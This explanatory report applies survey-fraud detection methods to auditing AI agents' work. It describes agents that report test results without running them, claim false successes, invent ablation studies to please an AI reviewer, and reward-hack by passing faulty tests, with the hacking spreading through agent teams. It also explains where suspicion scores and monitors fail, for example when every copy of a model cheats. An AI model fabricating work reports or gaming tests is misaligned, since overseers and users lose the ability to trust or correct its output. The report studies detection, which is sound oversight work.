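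Pew had a stake in the outcome because Kuriakose and Robbins had examined its international surveys, among others. But anyone can check Pew's main objection with simple arithmetic, and *can you trust international surveys* (2016), a post on a statistics blog, independently notes that the method involves many arbitrary choices and a simplified baseline. According to Simanaitis (2016), Kuriakose and Robbins conceded that the rule need not suit every survey but defended it for large-scale assessments. The criticism seems to rule out a single limit for all surveys, but it does not show that the suspected surveys were sound.

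Near-duplicates are more useful for comparing interviewers within one survey, where everyone asks the same questions. In PASS, Schwanhäuser averaged the share of matching answers among each interviewer's cases. The two fabricators had the two highest averages. But interviewers with larger workloads also tend to have more matches, and those who work in uniform neighbourhoods probably do too.

### Copies and near-copies in agent runs

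An agent might present stored output from an earlier run as new work. Comparing traces for similarity would be a poor way to catch this, because honest agent runs can be nearly identical. Every condition that Pew found to increase matches between honest survey respondents can apply to agents at once. The runs may all come from the same model with the same instructions, the model may have only a few tools to choose from, and there may be thousands of runs to compare.

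If an agent really does check the same website every morning, Tuesday's trace should look much like Monday's. Longer tasks leave more room for variation, but a fixed limit on how similar traces can be would still be unwise.

Checks for copied work should focus on details that ought to differ each time the work is done. Two measurements of a program's running time should rarely agree to the last microsecond, and a web page that shows the current time should not show yesterday's. New calls should also have new IDs and timestamps in the harness log. If these details match those from earlier work, the agent may have copied its result, although a tool that returns stored results could produce the same match. These checks are inferred from how agents and their tools work, and their error rates are unknown.

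### Identifying the model that did the work

Survey organisations also check that the interviewer spoke to the right person. A customer who pays for work by a particular AI model has a similar concern, because the provider could secretly substitute a cheaper one. *AgentTrace* (Zhao, Wu and Zhang, 2026) identifies the model from how it recovers from errors.

The auditor asks the agent to copy an awkward string, such as an ID containing an invisible character, exactly into a tool call. Models divide text into tokens differently, and some tend to garble the string, so the tool rejects the call. The agent sees the error and tries again. Llama-3-8B often cuts the string short and gets stuck repeating failed attempts, while the larger Llama-3-70B more often encodes the invisible character correctly and succeeds.

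The system uses the first error to help identify the family of models and the sequence of repairs to help distinguish models within that family. For each candidate model, it estimates from earlier tests how likely one kind of repair is to follow another. It then picks the model under which the observed sequences are most likely.

With six candidate models and 50 test strings, the method was right 96 per cent of the time, although the substitutes had instructions to pose as GPT-4o. Counting the repairs but ignoring their order reduced accuracy to 77 per cent. Using only the first error reduced it to 66.8 per cent and could not separate models of the same family. With only ten strings, the full method was right 92.8 per cent of the time.

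These are good results, but the models are old. As described, the method always picks from a list of candidates, so it would name the wrong model if the provider used one that was not on the list. A provider could also weaken the signal by cleaning up tool calls before they reach the tool. Zhao and colleagues assume the provider may change the model, its instructions and how random its output is, but not the software that handles its tool calls.

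### Why the right order is not enough

An agent can carry out every required step in order and still do the work badly. Qwen3-Next-80B had the second-highest compliance of the seven models that Elkoussy and Perez tested, but gave the wrong answer in more than half of its runs. Their compliance score depends mostly on the structure of the run and little on the exact values passed to each tool, so one arithmetic mistake barely lowers it. This weighting is sensible for finding skipped steps, but anyone who wants a correct answer has to check the answer too.

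A false report can also satisfy the grounding rule. Suppose a test run returns "payment.py: 3 tests failed" and the agent reports that payment.py passed all 3 tests. The agent ran the tests before reporting, and both the file name and the number appear in the output. The report satisfies all three kinds of rule, because none of them checks whether the reported result matches the result in the output.

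The interviewers in PASS did something similar when they did ask the questions, rewording the answer scales and steering people towards particular answers. The software could have recorded each question in the right order and at a believable pace. Someone had to listen to the recordings to find out what the interviewers had said.

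## Combining signals into a suspicion score

A single indicator rarely shows whether an interviewer is honest. Short interviews and missing telephone numbers can each have an innocent explanation. An honest interviewer is much less likely to be unusual on ten indicators at once, all in the direction expected from fabrication. Survey researchers therefore add many weak indicators into one score and investigate the interviewers with the highest scores.

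### The meta-indicator

Schwanhäuser, Sakshaug and Kosyakova (2022) proposed a simple score of this kind, the meta-indicator, in *How to Catch a Falsifier*. Indicators come in different units, such as minutes and percentages, so the first step puts them on a common scale. For each interviewer and each indicator:

z = (interviewer's average − average of all interviewers) ÷ standard deviation across interviewers

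A z of 2 means that the interviewer is two standard deviations above the average. The next step aligns the signs so that a positive value is always the suspicious one. Short interviews are suspicious, for example, so the z for duration changes sign. The meta-indicator is then the sum:

meta-indicator = z₁ + z₂ + … + zₙ

Here is an invented example with three interviewers and three indicators. The figures in brackets are the z values after aligning the signs.

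| Interviewer | Average duration (short is suspicious) | Middle answers on rating scales (many is suspicious) | Telephone numbers recorded (few is suspicious) | Meta-indicator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 60 minutes (−1) | 30% (0) | 90% (−1) | −2 |
| Q | 50 minutes (0) | 20% (−1) | 70% (+1) | 0 |
| R | 40 minutes (+1) | 40% (+1) | 80% (0) | +2 |

Q recorded the fewest telephone numbers but also the fewest middle answers, and these cancel out in the score. R has the highest score because two indicators both raise it.

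The survey organisation then flags anyone whose score is more than a set number of standard deviations above the average, often two. R's score is only one standard deviation above the average, so this rule would not flag R. Nobody in a group of three could be flagged at a threshold of two, because an extreme score also increases the standard deviation. In a group of n workers, the highest possible score is (n − 1) ÷ √n standard deviations above the average. That is about 1.15 for three workers and does not pass 2 until there are six, so the method needs a fairly large staff.

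### A test with three known fabricators

The test used Schwanhäuser's German refugee survey, which had 98 interviewers, including three confirmed fabricators. One fabricator had invented all 289 of her interviews with individual respondents. The other two, with 46 and 16 interviews, began inventing whole interviews in the second half of the fieldwork. Schwanhäuser and colleagues calculated 32 indicators, including durations, missing contact details, patterns in the answers and the interviewer's rating of how the interview went.

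They compared the meta-indicator at three thresholds with two forms of cluster analysis, which sorts similar interviewers into groups.

| Method | Fabricators caught, out of 3 | Honest interviewers flagged, out of 95 |
|---|---|---|
| Meta-indicator, 1.75 standard deviations | 3 | 2 |
| Meta-indicator, 2 standard deviations | 3 | 2 |
| Meta-indicator, 2.25 standard deviations | 1 | 2 |
| Cluster analysis, Ward's linkage | 3 | 2 |
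| Cluster analysis, single linkage | 3 | 3 |

With the threshold at 2.25 standard deviations, the meta-indicator missed two of the three fabricators (67 per cent). The paper's results table lists 40 per cent, which is almost certainly an error, because the 95.9 per cent accuracy in the same table implies four mistakes among 98 interviewers (two fabricators missed and two honest interviewers flagged).

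One of the two it missed was the woman who had invented 289 interviews. The two honest interviewers stayed above the threshold. Each had conducted fewer than five interviews, so their averages were unreliable. The meta-indicator does not adjust for this, and requiring a minimum number of interviews would probably have removed both false alarms.

The score also only narrowly caught all three fabricators at a threshold of two standard deviations. When the researchers recalculated it with one indicator left out, it sometimes missed one of them. At 1.75 standard deviations, it caught all three every time, with no extra false alarms. Schwanhäuser and colleagues call their thresholds arbitrary and recommend a lenient one.

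Duration was among the strongest signals. In a statistical model that used all 32 indicators to separate fabricators from the rest, average interview length ranked first and length per question second. When each indicator was considered separately, these two ranked only sixth and seventh, behind measures such as the share of middle answers on rating scales. Five of the 32 indicators pointed in the wrong direction, all from a short questionnaire about the household.

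The two duration measures overlap so much that Schwanhäuser and colleagues think one would be enough. In a plain sum, two indicators that measure nearly the same thing give it double weight. An agent's run time, number of steps, token count and cost overlap in much the same way, so a score that added all four would mostly measure how long the run was.

### Grouping similar interviewers

Cluster analysis treats each interviewer as a point in a space with one dimension per indicator, then groups the points that lie close together. Ward's linkage merges groups so that each stays as compact as possible. Single linkage merges the groups with the closest members, which tends to leave outliers on their own.

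Someone still has to decide how many groups to use and which of them looks suspicious. In the refugee survey, one standard criterion favoured two groups, of 68 and 30 interviewers. Another favoured four, of 42, 26, 25 and 5. The researchers chose four groups because they expected few fabricators, and the smallest group contained all three fabricators. With two groups, 30 interviewers would have come under suspicion.

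The same problem arose on a larger scale in SHARE, a survey of people aged 50 and over in 27 European countries and Israel. After the sixth round, the fieldwork agency in one country reported that 18 interviewers in nearby regions had fabricated 686 interviews. In *Preventing interview falsifications during fieldwork*, Bergmann, Schuller and Malter (2019) sorted that country's interviews into two clusters using data on both the answers and the interviewing process. The suspicious cluster contained 91 per cent of the fabricated interviews and only 5 per cent of the valid ones.

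The researchers then used the method during the seventh round, when nobody knew who was fabricating. The first analysis split 1,621 interviews almost in half. To reduce the number of suspects, they added a second model that estimated how clearly each interview belonged to the suspicious cluster. They flagged an interviewer only if more than half of that person's interviews scored above 95 per cent. This left nine interviewers, and the agencies could not confirm that any of them had fabricated interviews.

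By the end of the round, the agencies had also made a large number of random checks for comparison.

| How the interviews were chosen | Checked | Confirmed as fabricated | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged by the method | 1,226 | 52 | 4.2% |
| At random | 28,719 | 67 | 0.23% |

A flagged interview was 18 times as likely to turn out fabricated as one chosen at random. But the method found only 44 per cent of the confirmed fabrications, and about 96 per cent of its flags did not lead to a confirmed fabrication. The factor of 18 is also rough, because the 52 fabricated interviews came from two interviewers and the agencies counted an interview as valid if they could not reach the respondent or the respondent could not remember it.

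Performance probably dropped mainly because fabrication was much rarer. In the sixth-round data, 22 per cent of interviews were fabricated, while confirmed cases made up 0.17 per cent of the seventh round. An algorithm that must divide interviews into two groups will do so even when neither group consists of fabricated interviews. The countries and interviewers also differed between the rounds.

Bergmann and colleagues concluded that paradata, such as interviews per day, predicted fabrication better than the answers did, but their evidence is weak. Their model predicted which cluster an interview belonged to, and the clusters came from the same indicators. The model therefore shows which indicators separated the clusters, but the clusters matched confirmed fabrication poorly.

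Some surveys give each interviewer too few cases for a reliable average. *Do Falsifiers Leave Traces?* (Walzenbach, 2021) therefore scored individual interviews. The data came from a German survey on fair pay, in which 44 of 821 face-to-face interviews were known fabrications. A model based on answer patterns flagged the most suspicious 5 per cent, which included 22 of the fabricated interviews and 20 real ones. The best sign of fabrication was a lack of extreme answers. Real respondents chose the top of the rating scale 20 per cent of the time, compared with 8 per cent for fabricators.

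The model was trained on the same 821 interviews it then classified, so it would probably do worse on new ones. Someone scoring single agent runs would face the same difficulty as Walzenbach of having only one piece of work to judge each time.

### Changes over time

An average can miss a fabricator who invents typical answers. Olbrich (2024), in *Essays on deliberate errors in surveys*, therefore looks at how an interviewer's work changes over the fieldwork period. The main measure is how much the answers vary within a block of questions that share a rating scale. Someone who ticks "agree" for every question has a very low value.

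Olbrich fits a multilevel model, which estimates values for the whole staff and each interviewer's departure from them:

variety of answers = (general level + own level) + (general trend + own trend) × log(interview number) + random scatter

The amount of scatter can also differ between interviewers, so the model estimates three things about each one: how varied the answers usually are, whether that variety rises or falls over time, and how much it changes from one interview to the next.

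In the refugee survey, the model flagged the interviewer who invented 289 interviews because her scatter was low. Her level and trend were ordinary, but the variety of answers hardly changed from one interview to the next, whereas with real people it would have. She had apparently found a believable pattern and kept to it. For the other two fabricators, the variety fell over time, perhaps because they became less careful or because they switched from real interviews to invented ones.

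When Olbrich did this analysis, the survey organisation knew about only the first fabricator. It confirmed the other two after receiving these results and those from other statistical checks. This is better evidence than most tests of such methods offer, because the model helped find fabricators nobody had yet caught.

The model also had failures. It flagged an interviewer with only eight interviews, whom neither the other statistical methods nor the organisation's checks had flagged. Trends are hard to estimate from fewer than about ten interviews. When Olbrich replaced the main measure with extreme answers or with rounded numbers, neither version flagged all three fabricators.

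Scatter may be a useful measure for agents too. If an agent claims to have timed fifty programs, real times should vary with the programs and the load on the machine, while invented ones may vary too little. Trends are less promising across separate runs, since a model normally learns nothing between runs unless it keeps notes or its developer updates it. They could still be useful within a long run, where an agent may check each item at first and later only claim to. Both suggestions are inferences, since there seems to be no published test of either on agents.

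### Why most flags are wrong

Even a good score produces mostly false alarms when fabrication is rare. Suppose an agent fabricates results in 100 of 10,000 runs. A score with the same rates as Birnbaum's classifier for fabricated survey interviews would catch 79 per cent of the fabricated runs and wrongly flag 8 per cent of the honest ones, which gives 79 correct flags and 792 false alarms. An agent check might do better or worse.

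- Of the 100 fabricated runs, the score flags 79.
- Of the 9,900 honest runs, it flags 792.
- Of the 871 flags, 79 are right, which is 9.1 per cent.

A random sample of 871 runs would contain about nine fabricated ones, so the score is nine times better than random sampling at finding fabricated runs. This makes it a good way to decide which runs to examine. But ten out of eleven flagged runs are honest, so a flag alone cannot justify rejecting the work.

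The general formula is:

share of flags that are right = b × d ÷ (b × d + (1 − b) × f)

Here b is the base rate, d the share of fabricated runs that the score catches, and f the false-positive rate. The base rate matters a lot, and the rates measured for agents vary widely. The table changes only the base rate. The lowest is the rate of lying that Anthropic's classifier found in training episodes of Claude Mythos 5.1, and the highest is the rate of false claims of success that Advani found among all customer-service runs.

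| Base rate | Fabricated runs among 10,000 | Fabricated runs flagged | Honest runs flagged | Flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.18% | 18 | 14 | 799 | 1.7% |
| 1% | 100 | 79 | 792 | 9.1% |
| 6.2% | 620 | 490 | 750 | 39% |

A second check can improve these odds considerably. Suppose it has the same error rates and examines only the 871 flagged runs. It would flag about 62 of the 79 fabricated runs and 63 of the 792 honest ones, so about half of the runs still flagged would be fabricated. However, the two checks together would miss 38 of the 100 fabricated runs, compared with 21 for the first check alone.

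This assumes the two checks make unrelated mistakes. A low token count and a short run time would often flag the same honest runs, those with easy tasks, so the second check would remove few false alarms. A low token count and a missing tool call are a better pair, because an easy task explains the first but not the second.

### When the workers are copies of one another

The meta-indicator and cluster analysis find fabricators by comparing workers with one another. This works if there are many workers, most of them are honest, and they act independently. Schwanhäuser and colleagues warn that both methods may fail if most interviewers fabricate. That is unusual in a large survey, but it could easily happen with agents, because thousands of runs may come from one model with the same instructions.

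Suppose such a model completes 1,000 programming tasks and in 900 of them reports test results without having run the tests. If each fabricated run scores 1 on this indicator and each honest run scores 0, the average is 0.9 and the standard deviation is 0.3. The fabricated runs have a z-score of only (1 − 0.9) ÷ 0.3, or 0.33, and no reasonable threshold would flag them. The honest runs have a z-score of −3, so a check for unusual runs in either direction would flag them instead.

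If all 1,000 runs were fabricated, the standard deviation would be zero and the score would be undefined. Adding more runs would not help, because standardising removes whatever all the workers have in common. The 1,000 runs are more like 1,000 interviews by one interviewer than the work of 1,000 interviewers. In this sense, a company that uses three models has a staff of three, which is too few for any of them to be more than two standard deviations from the mean.

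Human interviewers who fabricate data are easier to tell apart than copies of one AI model because they tend to invent different answers. Landrock (2017) found in *How Interviewer Effects Differ in Real and Falsified Survey Data* that invented answers resembled the interviewer's own answers to the same questions, while real interviews showed no sign of the interviewer's influence. Copies of one model presumably share their guesses as well as their habits, so their fabrications would agree with one another and look normal.

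Survey researchers can partly deal with a whole team that behaves badly by comparing it with other teams. Olbrich examined an economic survey that ran in ten countries for ten years, treating each country in each year as one unit. The method, an isolation forest, repeatedly splits the data at random and looks for units that become separated from the rest after only a few splits. Several country-years looked so unusual that the organisers removed them from the published data. Researchers could similarly compare whole models or set-ups on the same tasks, provided there are enough of them.

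### Cheating that spreads

Agents that work together may not act independently even if they run on different models. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, gave agents programming problems, each with one faulty test that correct code would fail. An honest agent could submit correct code anyway or report the fault, while a cheating agent broke its instructions by writing code to pass the faulty test.

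When agents running OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna worked alone, 7 per cent cheated. In teams, each agent could open a record of the code its teammates had submitted. Of the agents that saw a teammate's cheat marked as accepted in that record, 94 per cent cheated too, compared with 4 per cent of those that saw only honest work. In one experiment, every agent that cheated wrote its own code, so a search for copied text would not have shown that the cheats were connected.

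Cheating spread even when a reviewer rejected it. An AI reviewer approved only one of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents who then saw a cheat in the record also cheated. Vaid also built networks of 256 agents, in which each agent saw the work of six neighbours without any "accepted" labels. In these networks, 44 per cent of agents with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2 per cent of the others.

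In a team where 94 per cent of agents cheat, a score that looks for outliers would flag the honest agents. Calibrating the score on agents working alone would not solve the problem, because the same model behaved so differently in a team. Even one sentence in the instructions made a large difference. Among agents working alone, 30 of 68 cheated when told that code passing the visible tests would be accepted. Among agents in teams that had an empty record and no such sentence, only 4 of 68 did.

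The experiments measured forbidden shortcuts in code, so it is an inference that false reports would spread in the same way. The charity's supposed endorsement that passed between agents in the AI Village suggests that they can. But the shortcuts did not always spread. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see a teammate's accepted cheat, and all 3,055 agents followed the rule when the networks moved on to a second problem.

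After confirming one case of fabrication, a checker can use a record of which agents read whose work to find and examine the agents that saw it, even if their scores are ordinary. Schwanhäuser and colleagues similarly chose not to adjust their indicators for region, since doing so could have hidden fabricators who worked together in one area. Adjusting an agent's score for its team's average would be unwise for the same reason.

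### Other baselines

If the other runs are a poor standard of comparison, a checker can use tasks where the truth is known. In *What the Trace Shows and What the Label Says*, Adeniji, Shilpika and Papka (2026) gave eight models arithmetic problems and a calculator that returned a wrong number 15 per cent of the time. They recorded the correct result of every calculation, so they could see whether an agent had used a wrong result. A similar test with planted tool failures could measure how often a suspicion score detects fabrication and how often it flags honest runs.

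Comparing runs with and without faults makes faults seem more harmful than they are, because an agent that struggles makes more calls and so encounters more faults. For nemotron-3-ultra, this comparison suggested that a fault lowered accuracy by about 26 percentage points. When the researchers compared runs only by whether the first call was faulty, the difference was 8.4 points.

Results from one task may also not carry over to another, so a score calibrated on easy tasks could be badly wrong on hard ones. Three of the models repeated a faulty calculation 41 to 70 per cent of the time on the arithmetic problems. No model repeated one on the chemistry questions, although the calculator was the same. The chemistry numbers were energies with several decimal places, which a model can't easily check without a calculator. Agents used 11 per cent of the wrong results in arithmetic and 63 per cent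 in chemistry, excluding cases where the trace didn't show which value they used. The faults differed between the two tasks, so the exact size of the change is uncertain.

Another option is to compare the model with others on the same task. If five models open a file and the sixth reports its contents without opening it, there is good reason to look at the sixth. But models also differ for reasons unrelated to honesty. On the arithmetic problems, Llama-3.1-70B used the calculator's wrong value in 63 per cent of cases and Gemma-4-31B in 3 per cent. And if several models have learned the same bad habit from similar training, comparing them will not reveal it.

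A model's earlier versions are the closest comparison. They help find changes after an update, but not habits the model has always had. A small change may also be ordinary variation between runs. Adeniji and colleagues ran some questions twice under identical conditions, using the setting meant to make a model's output least random. Between the two runs, 8 per cent of gpt-oss-20b's answers changed from right to wrong or the reverse, compared with 1 per cent for Mistral-Large-3.

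Landrock recommends having interviewers fill in the questionnaire themselves, so that the organisation can compare their own answers with the ones they submit. A checker could likewise ask a model for its best guess without tools and use that as another baseline. If the agent later reports exactly that figure as a search result, but the search returned something else, the agent has probably reported its guess. This would work best for unusual numbers, since a correct guess about a well-known fact would match the search result anyway.

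### Errors in the indicators

If an indicator measures the wrong thing, adding it to others cannot fix it. For agents, the indicators often come from detectors, which are programs that read a trace and attach a label such as "verified". In an October 2026 study, Adeniji and colleagues used a calculator experiment mainly to audit such labels.

In one trace, the calculator returned 5 for 2 × 3. Claude Opus 4.8 continued with 6, without repeating the calculation or mentioning the error. One detector recorded that the wrong value had not spread, and another recorded that the agent had not verified anything. Both labels followed the detectors' rules, but someone who saw only the second would think the agent had accepted the calculator's result without checking it. Depending on the model, agents silently corrected between 10 and 85 per cent of the faults whose effect the researchers could determine.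 In these cases the agent's answer may be right, but a report that credits it to the calculator would be false.

The "verified" label was the least reliable. It agreed with a human reviewer on 67 of 81 traces, but most of the traces contained no verification. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for agreement by chance and 1 for perfect agreement, was only 0.29. In 12 of the 14 disagreements, the detector gave the agent too much credit. It counted any repeated calculation as a check, so an agent stuck in a loop looked careful. Ten of the 14 disagreements came from nemotron-3-ultra, so a suspicion score that used this label would make that model look more trustworthy than it is.

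The other labels, such as whether the answer was correct and whether a wrong value had spread, matched the reviewer's in every case that could be compared. This is weaker evidence than an independent check would be, because the reviewer could see the automatic labels and the researchers had used some of the same traces to improve one of the detectors. Two other people then labelled 40 traces without seeing any existing labels. They agreed with the detector on whether each answer was correct. Their agreement with each other on whether the agent had verified its work was no better than the detector's agreement with the first reviewer. Verification may be hard to recognise in a trace, in which case a better detector would not solve the problem.

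Technical failures can also distort a score. On the chemistry task without planted faults, gpt-oss-20b appeared to answer only 52 per cent of questions correctly. Many of its runs had ended because the server failed to process a tool call. In the runs that the server handled properly, the model answered 97 per cent correctly. Treating every unfinished run as skipped work would have raised the model's suspicion score because of the server's errors.

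Adeniji and colleagues recommend storing each label with the evidence for it, whether the question applied to that run, whether something cut the run short, and any human corrections. A suspicion score could then leave out indicators that did not apply to a run, such as re-checking when the server ended the run after the first call.

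## Confirming a suspicion with outside evidence

A survey organisation can use a high suspicion score only to decide where to investigate. To confirm or dismiss the suspicion, it needs evidence from outside the suspect data, such as the respondent's account or a recording of the interview.

### Re-interviews

Re-interviews usually start with a telephone call to check that the interview took place and that the interviewer asked all the questions. DeMatteis and colleagues report that organisations typically re-interview 5 to 15 per cent of the sample. The US Census Bureau aims to contact people within two weeks, before they forget. In its surveys from the 1980s, re-interviews confirmed 83 per cent of suspected cases of falsification.

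Respondents sometimes confirm interviews that never happened, though. In a 1969 study by Hauck, 14 of 100 people who had not been interviewed said they had been. A single re-interview can therefore clear an interviewer who fabricated data. Checking several households makes this much less likely. If each household had a 14 per cent chance of confirming an invented interview, and their errors were unrelated, two households would both do so only about 2 per cent of the time.

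People also forget real interviews, which puts honest interviewers under suspicion. The SHARE agencies avoided this by counting an interview as valid when the person didn't remember it, but this approach probably lets some invented interviews through.

Re-interviews are short, so they can miss partial fabrication. Some respondents refuse to take part, and an interviewer can prevent a call by not recording a telephone number. If supervisors carry out the re-interviews, they can hide their own fabrication, so many organisations run them from a central office.

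Like Krejsa and colleagues, Hood and Bushery found that re-interviews worked better when targeted. For the US National Health Interview Survey, they flagged interviewers who had unusually many short interviews, missing telephone numbers or addresses coded as ineligible, after allowing for the area they worked in. Re-interviews found three falsifiers among the 83 flagged interviewers checked, or 3.6 per cent, compared with 0.2 per cent for random re-interviews. Three cases are too few for a precise comparison. Organisations still need random re-interviews to catch fabricators whose data look ordinary and to estimate how common fabrication is.

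### Audio recordings

A recording can reveal much more than a short telephone call can. Reviewers listen for keyboard clicks with no voices, an interviewer who talks but gets no reply, or the same respondent's voice in several interviews. They can also compare what the respondent said with what the interviewer typed to find miscoded filter questions. A silent recording is not conclusive, since something may have covered the microphone.

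The biggest gap is that respondents usually have to consent to being recorded. The interviewer asks for that consent, so he or she always knows which interviews the laptop is recording and may influence whether the respondent agrees.

Olbrich studied how much this matters using PASS, the German survey on work and welfare. PASS began recording face-to-face interviews in its tenth annual round, and roughly a third of respondents agreed to be recorded. Olbrich compared how long interviewers spent on the same questions before and after recording began, using only respondents who had kept the same interviewer for four rounds. This restriction removes many differences between the people who agreed and those who refused.

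The analysis covered 2,165 respondents, 795 of whom agreed to recording. Recording increased the time spent on two questions about social participation by 30 per cent, or about 15 seconds, and the time spent on a question about life satisfaction by 16 per cent, or about 3 seconds. The two groups' times had followed similar trends in earlier rounds, so the recordings probably caused the difference.

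Olbrich also counted interviews in which the social participation questions took less time than it takes to read them aloud at four words per second. About 30 per cent of interviews were this fast before recordings began, compared with about 2.5 per cent of recorded interviews in the tenth round.

The most convincing evidence comes from respondents who changed their decision about consent the following year. The share of overly fast readings rose from under 2 to 31 per cent among those who went from consenting to refusing, and fell from 24 to under 3 per cent among those who went from refusing to consenting. Differences between the kinds of people who consent and refuse can't easily explain both changes.

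The results suggest that recordings make interviewers look more careful than they are, because the same interviewers rushed when nobody was recording. But the study was not a randomised experiment, and it measured rushed reading, not invented interviews. Olbrich also found no change in the average answers to these questions, perhaps because experienced respondents already knew the questions.

### Location data, photographs and registers

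Location data can show that an interviewer was nowhere near the address. Some organisations use geofencing, which sets a virtual boundary around each address and sends an alert if the interview starts outside it.

In the 2010 US census, staff checking address lists were supposed to visit the homes. The Census Bureau looked for groups of six or more homes, excluding blocks of flats, whose recorded positions all fell within one square of about 40 feet or within adjacent squares. It found at least one such group in about 19,500 assignments, and some of the groups were at coffee shops or by the side of a road.

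A correct location is weaker evidence, since an interviewer can sit outside the right house and invent the answers. Photographs can help. One fishing survey required interviewers to photograph the fish, and such photographs are harder to fake than answers about the fish.

Population registers provide a check that doesn't depend on the interviewer or on the respondent's memory, but they may be out of date. When Koch compared German interviews with such registers, about a third of the mismatches in age or sex presumably had innocent explanations, such as typing errors.

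### Close monitoring in Venezuela

Castorena, Cohen and colleagues (2023), in *How Worried Should We Be?*, describe a survey that used most of these methods at once. They ran it across Venezuela from November 2016 to February 2017, during protests, looting and shortages. The interviewers' devices recorded parts of the interview, tracked its timing and location, and took a picture with the front camera.

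The 79 interviewers had seen the quality-control dashboard in training and knew that colleagues had lost their jobs for fabrication. They also knew that the device would record some questions, but not which ones.

Auditors reviewed every interview at least once during fieldwork, and a second auditor reviewed just over a third of them. When an interview looked suspicious, the picture often helped show where the interviewer had been, such as in a car, a shopping mall or, in one case, bed.

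The researchers cancelled and replaced more than 650 of the 1,500 interviews. They judged 460 of these to be fabricated. The rest had other problems, such as misread questions, but were probably real. Of the 79 interviewers, 46 had fabricated at least one interview. On average, these 46 submitted about 10 fabricated interviews and 21.5 real ones before losing their jobs.

Castorena and colleagues also report catching interviewers who tried to get round the checks in their surveys. Some interviewed friends at home, some discussed ways to avoid location monitoring, and some changed their voices to play the respondent on recordings. They give no figures for these tricks, and any count would leave out the interviewers who used them successfully.

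The fraud would have been hard to detect from the answers alone. The researchers compared 420 fraudulent interviews with 420 real ones from people of the same sex, age group and area. The average answers differed on 11.5 to 48.7 per cent of 113 questions, depending on the statistical correction, whereas random answers would have differed on 68 to 81 per cent. None of the fraudulent interviews reached the near-duplicate rule's 85 per cent threshold. Half of the fabricators had done at least five real interviews first, which may have taught them what believable answers looked like.

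Castorena and colleagues conclude that fabrication may do less harm to research than people fear. The correlations they examined were similar with and without the fraudulent interviews, and a survey in Peru with 116 probable fabrications gave similar results. Schräpler and Wagner, by contrast, found that even a few invented interviews can produce misleading regressions. But Castorena and colleagues compared only two regression models in Venezuela, so their conclusion may not hold for other analyses.

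The study shows that a large staff of closely monitored interviewers can still fabricate interviews on a huge scale, and that checking during fieldwork leaves time to replace the false data. It had no unmonitored comparison group, so it cannot show how many fabricated interviews the monitoring prevented.

### Inspecting what the agent left behind

An AI agent's trace already contains something like an audio recording, but some claims can only be settled with evidence from outside the trace. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) examines real conversations between programmers and agents. In one, the agent said it had fixed a database that was missing tables. It had changed the code, but the new code discarded every instruction for creating a table. The user found out by restarting the server and getting the same errors.

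Yang and colleagues found that 37 per cent of a random sample of 435 reports contained at least one false or unsupported claim. They also studied 395 claims that agents had retracted or corrected after a user objected. For 56 of these, the records were not enough to establish what had gone wrong.

The most direct outside check is to inspect the files, database or program that the agent was supposed to change. *Where Knowledge and Authority Sit Changes What an Agent Benchmark Can Resolve* (2026) replays the correct actions to find out what the database should contain, then compares that with the database the agent left.

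Asking another model to read the trace is a poor substitute for outside evidence. Advani tested five models as judges of whether customer-service agents had completed their tasks, and checked their verdicts against the database. The judges were scored by AUROC, the chance that a judge rates a random false success as more suspicious than a random real one, so guessing scores 0.5. No judge scored above 0.65, even with the full task specification, while a simple classifier based on word frequencies scored 0.83 on tasks it had not seen. The judges tended to accept confident closing messages. Some were older models, such as GPT-4o, so current models may do better.

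Inspection is especially useful when the agent's report describes research. *Jr. AI Scientist and Its Risk Report* (2025) describes a writing agent whose AI reviewer asked for more ablation studies, which remove one part of a system to see what it contributes. The agent often made these studies up, and its review scores improved. A person would have had to open the result files to discover that the experiments had never been run.

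The check itself can be faulty. *Veritas* (2026) audited the programs that benchmarks use to grade agents' work and confirmed defects in 27 of 82 tasks. One grader accepted a solution after the auditors had replaced its survival times with random numbers.

A checker can ask for a service's log when the agent claims to have done something outside its own computer. An airline can confirm whether a booking exists, much as a population register can confirm a survey respondent's age. The checker should make the request directly, because an agent that invented the booking could also invent the airline's answer. A signed receipt from the service would make the request unnecessary, but few services provide one. The service may refuse access, take time to update its records, or keep no record of the detail in dispute.

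### Running a step again

A re-run repeats a claimed step to see whether it gives the same result. It usually takes less effort than a re-interview, which requires finding people, persuading them to talk and relying on their memory. A re-run only needs a computer to repeat the exact command in the harness log. Checking a claim about a two-minute set of tests takes about two minutes of computer time.

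However, while a respondent can say whether an interview took place, a re-run can only show whether a program passes its tests. An agent that reported a pass without running the tests may have guessed right, so the checker still needs the log to find out whether it ran them.

In *Agent-as-a-Verifier*, Sun, Chen and colleagues (2026) replay the agent's commands in a container, an isolated computing environment, and inspect the resulting files and programs. One model lists what the task requires without seeing the agent's report, so the agent cannot redefine success as something easier. Other models propose checks, run them and review the evidence.

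The system distinguishes between evidence from the agent's record and evidence from checking the actual result. It never marks a task as verified on the record alone. If it cannot run a necessary check, it reports this and leaves the claim unconfirmed.

Sun and colleagues tested the system on 36 programming tasks, each with five earlier attempts, some successful and some not. It ranked a successful attempt first on 30 tasks, compared with 24 for a method that used the same model but only read the record. A successful attempt that tied for first also counted, which probably inflated the score of a system with only a few possible verdicts.

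Two of the six misses happened because the system relied on files the agent had changed, and two because it applied a requirement too literally. In the other two, it could not run the necessary software. Using the system while an agent worked also made the work take about ten times as long, so thorough verification takes far longer than repeating one command.

### What checks on agents' research have found

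Recent studies of AI research agents show that reproducing a number is only part of checking a claim. In *Letting AI Formulate the Research Question* (2026), a reviewer re-ran all five agent-drafted papers and reproduced the reported numbers, but found serious problems in the interpretation. One paper claimed an improvement even though the agent's own control tests, which should have shown no effect, produced changes just as large.

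Redoing the work independently is a tougher test. In *Kosmos*, Mitchener, Yiu and colleagues (2025) asked scientists to check 102 statements from three reports by their AI research system without seeing its code or cited sources. The scientists reproduced 85.5 per cent of the statements based on data analysis, but found only 57.9 per cent of those that combined findings into an interpretation to be accurate. Statements that failed the check were not necessarily fabricated, since two analysts can make different reasonable choices.

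*Into the Unknown* (2026) gave nine agents 15 open research problems each and used an AI judge to compare the 135 resulting papers with the underlying work. It found false claims of completed work in 68 papers and numbers that contradicted the evidence in 85. The best agent, GPT-6 Astra, had false claims of completed work in one paper and contradictory numbers in none.

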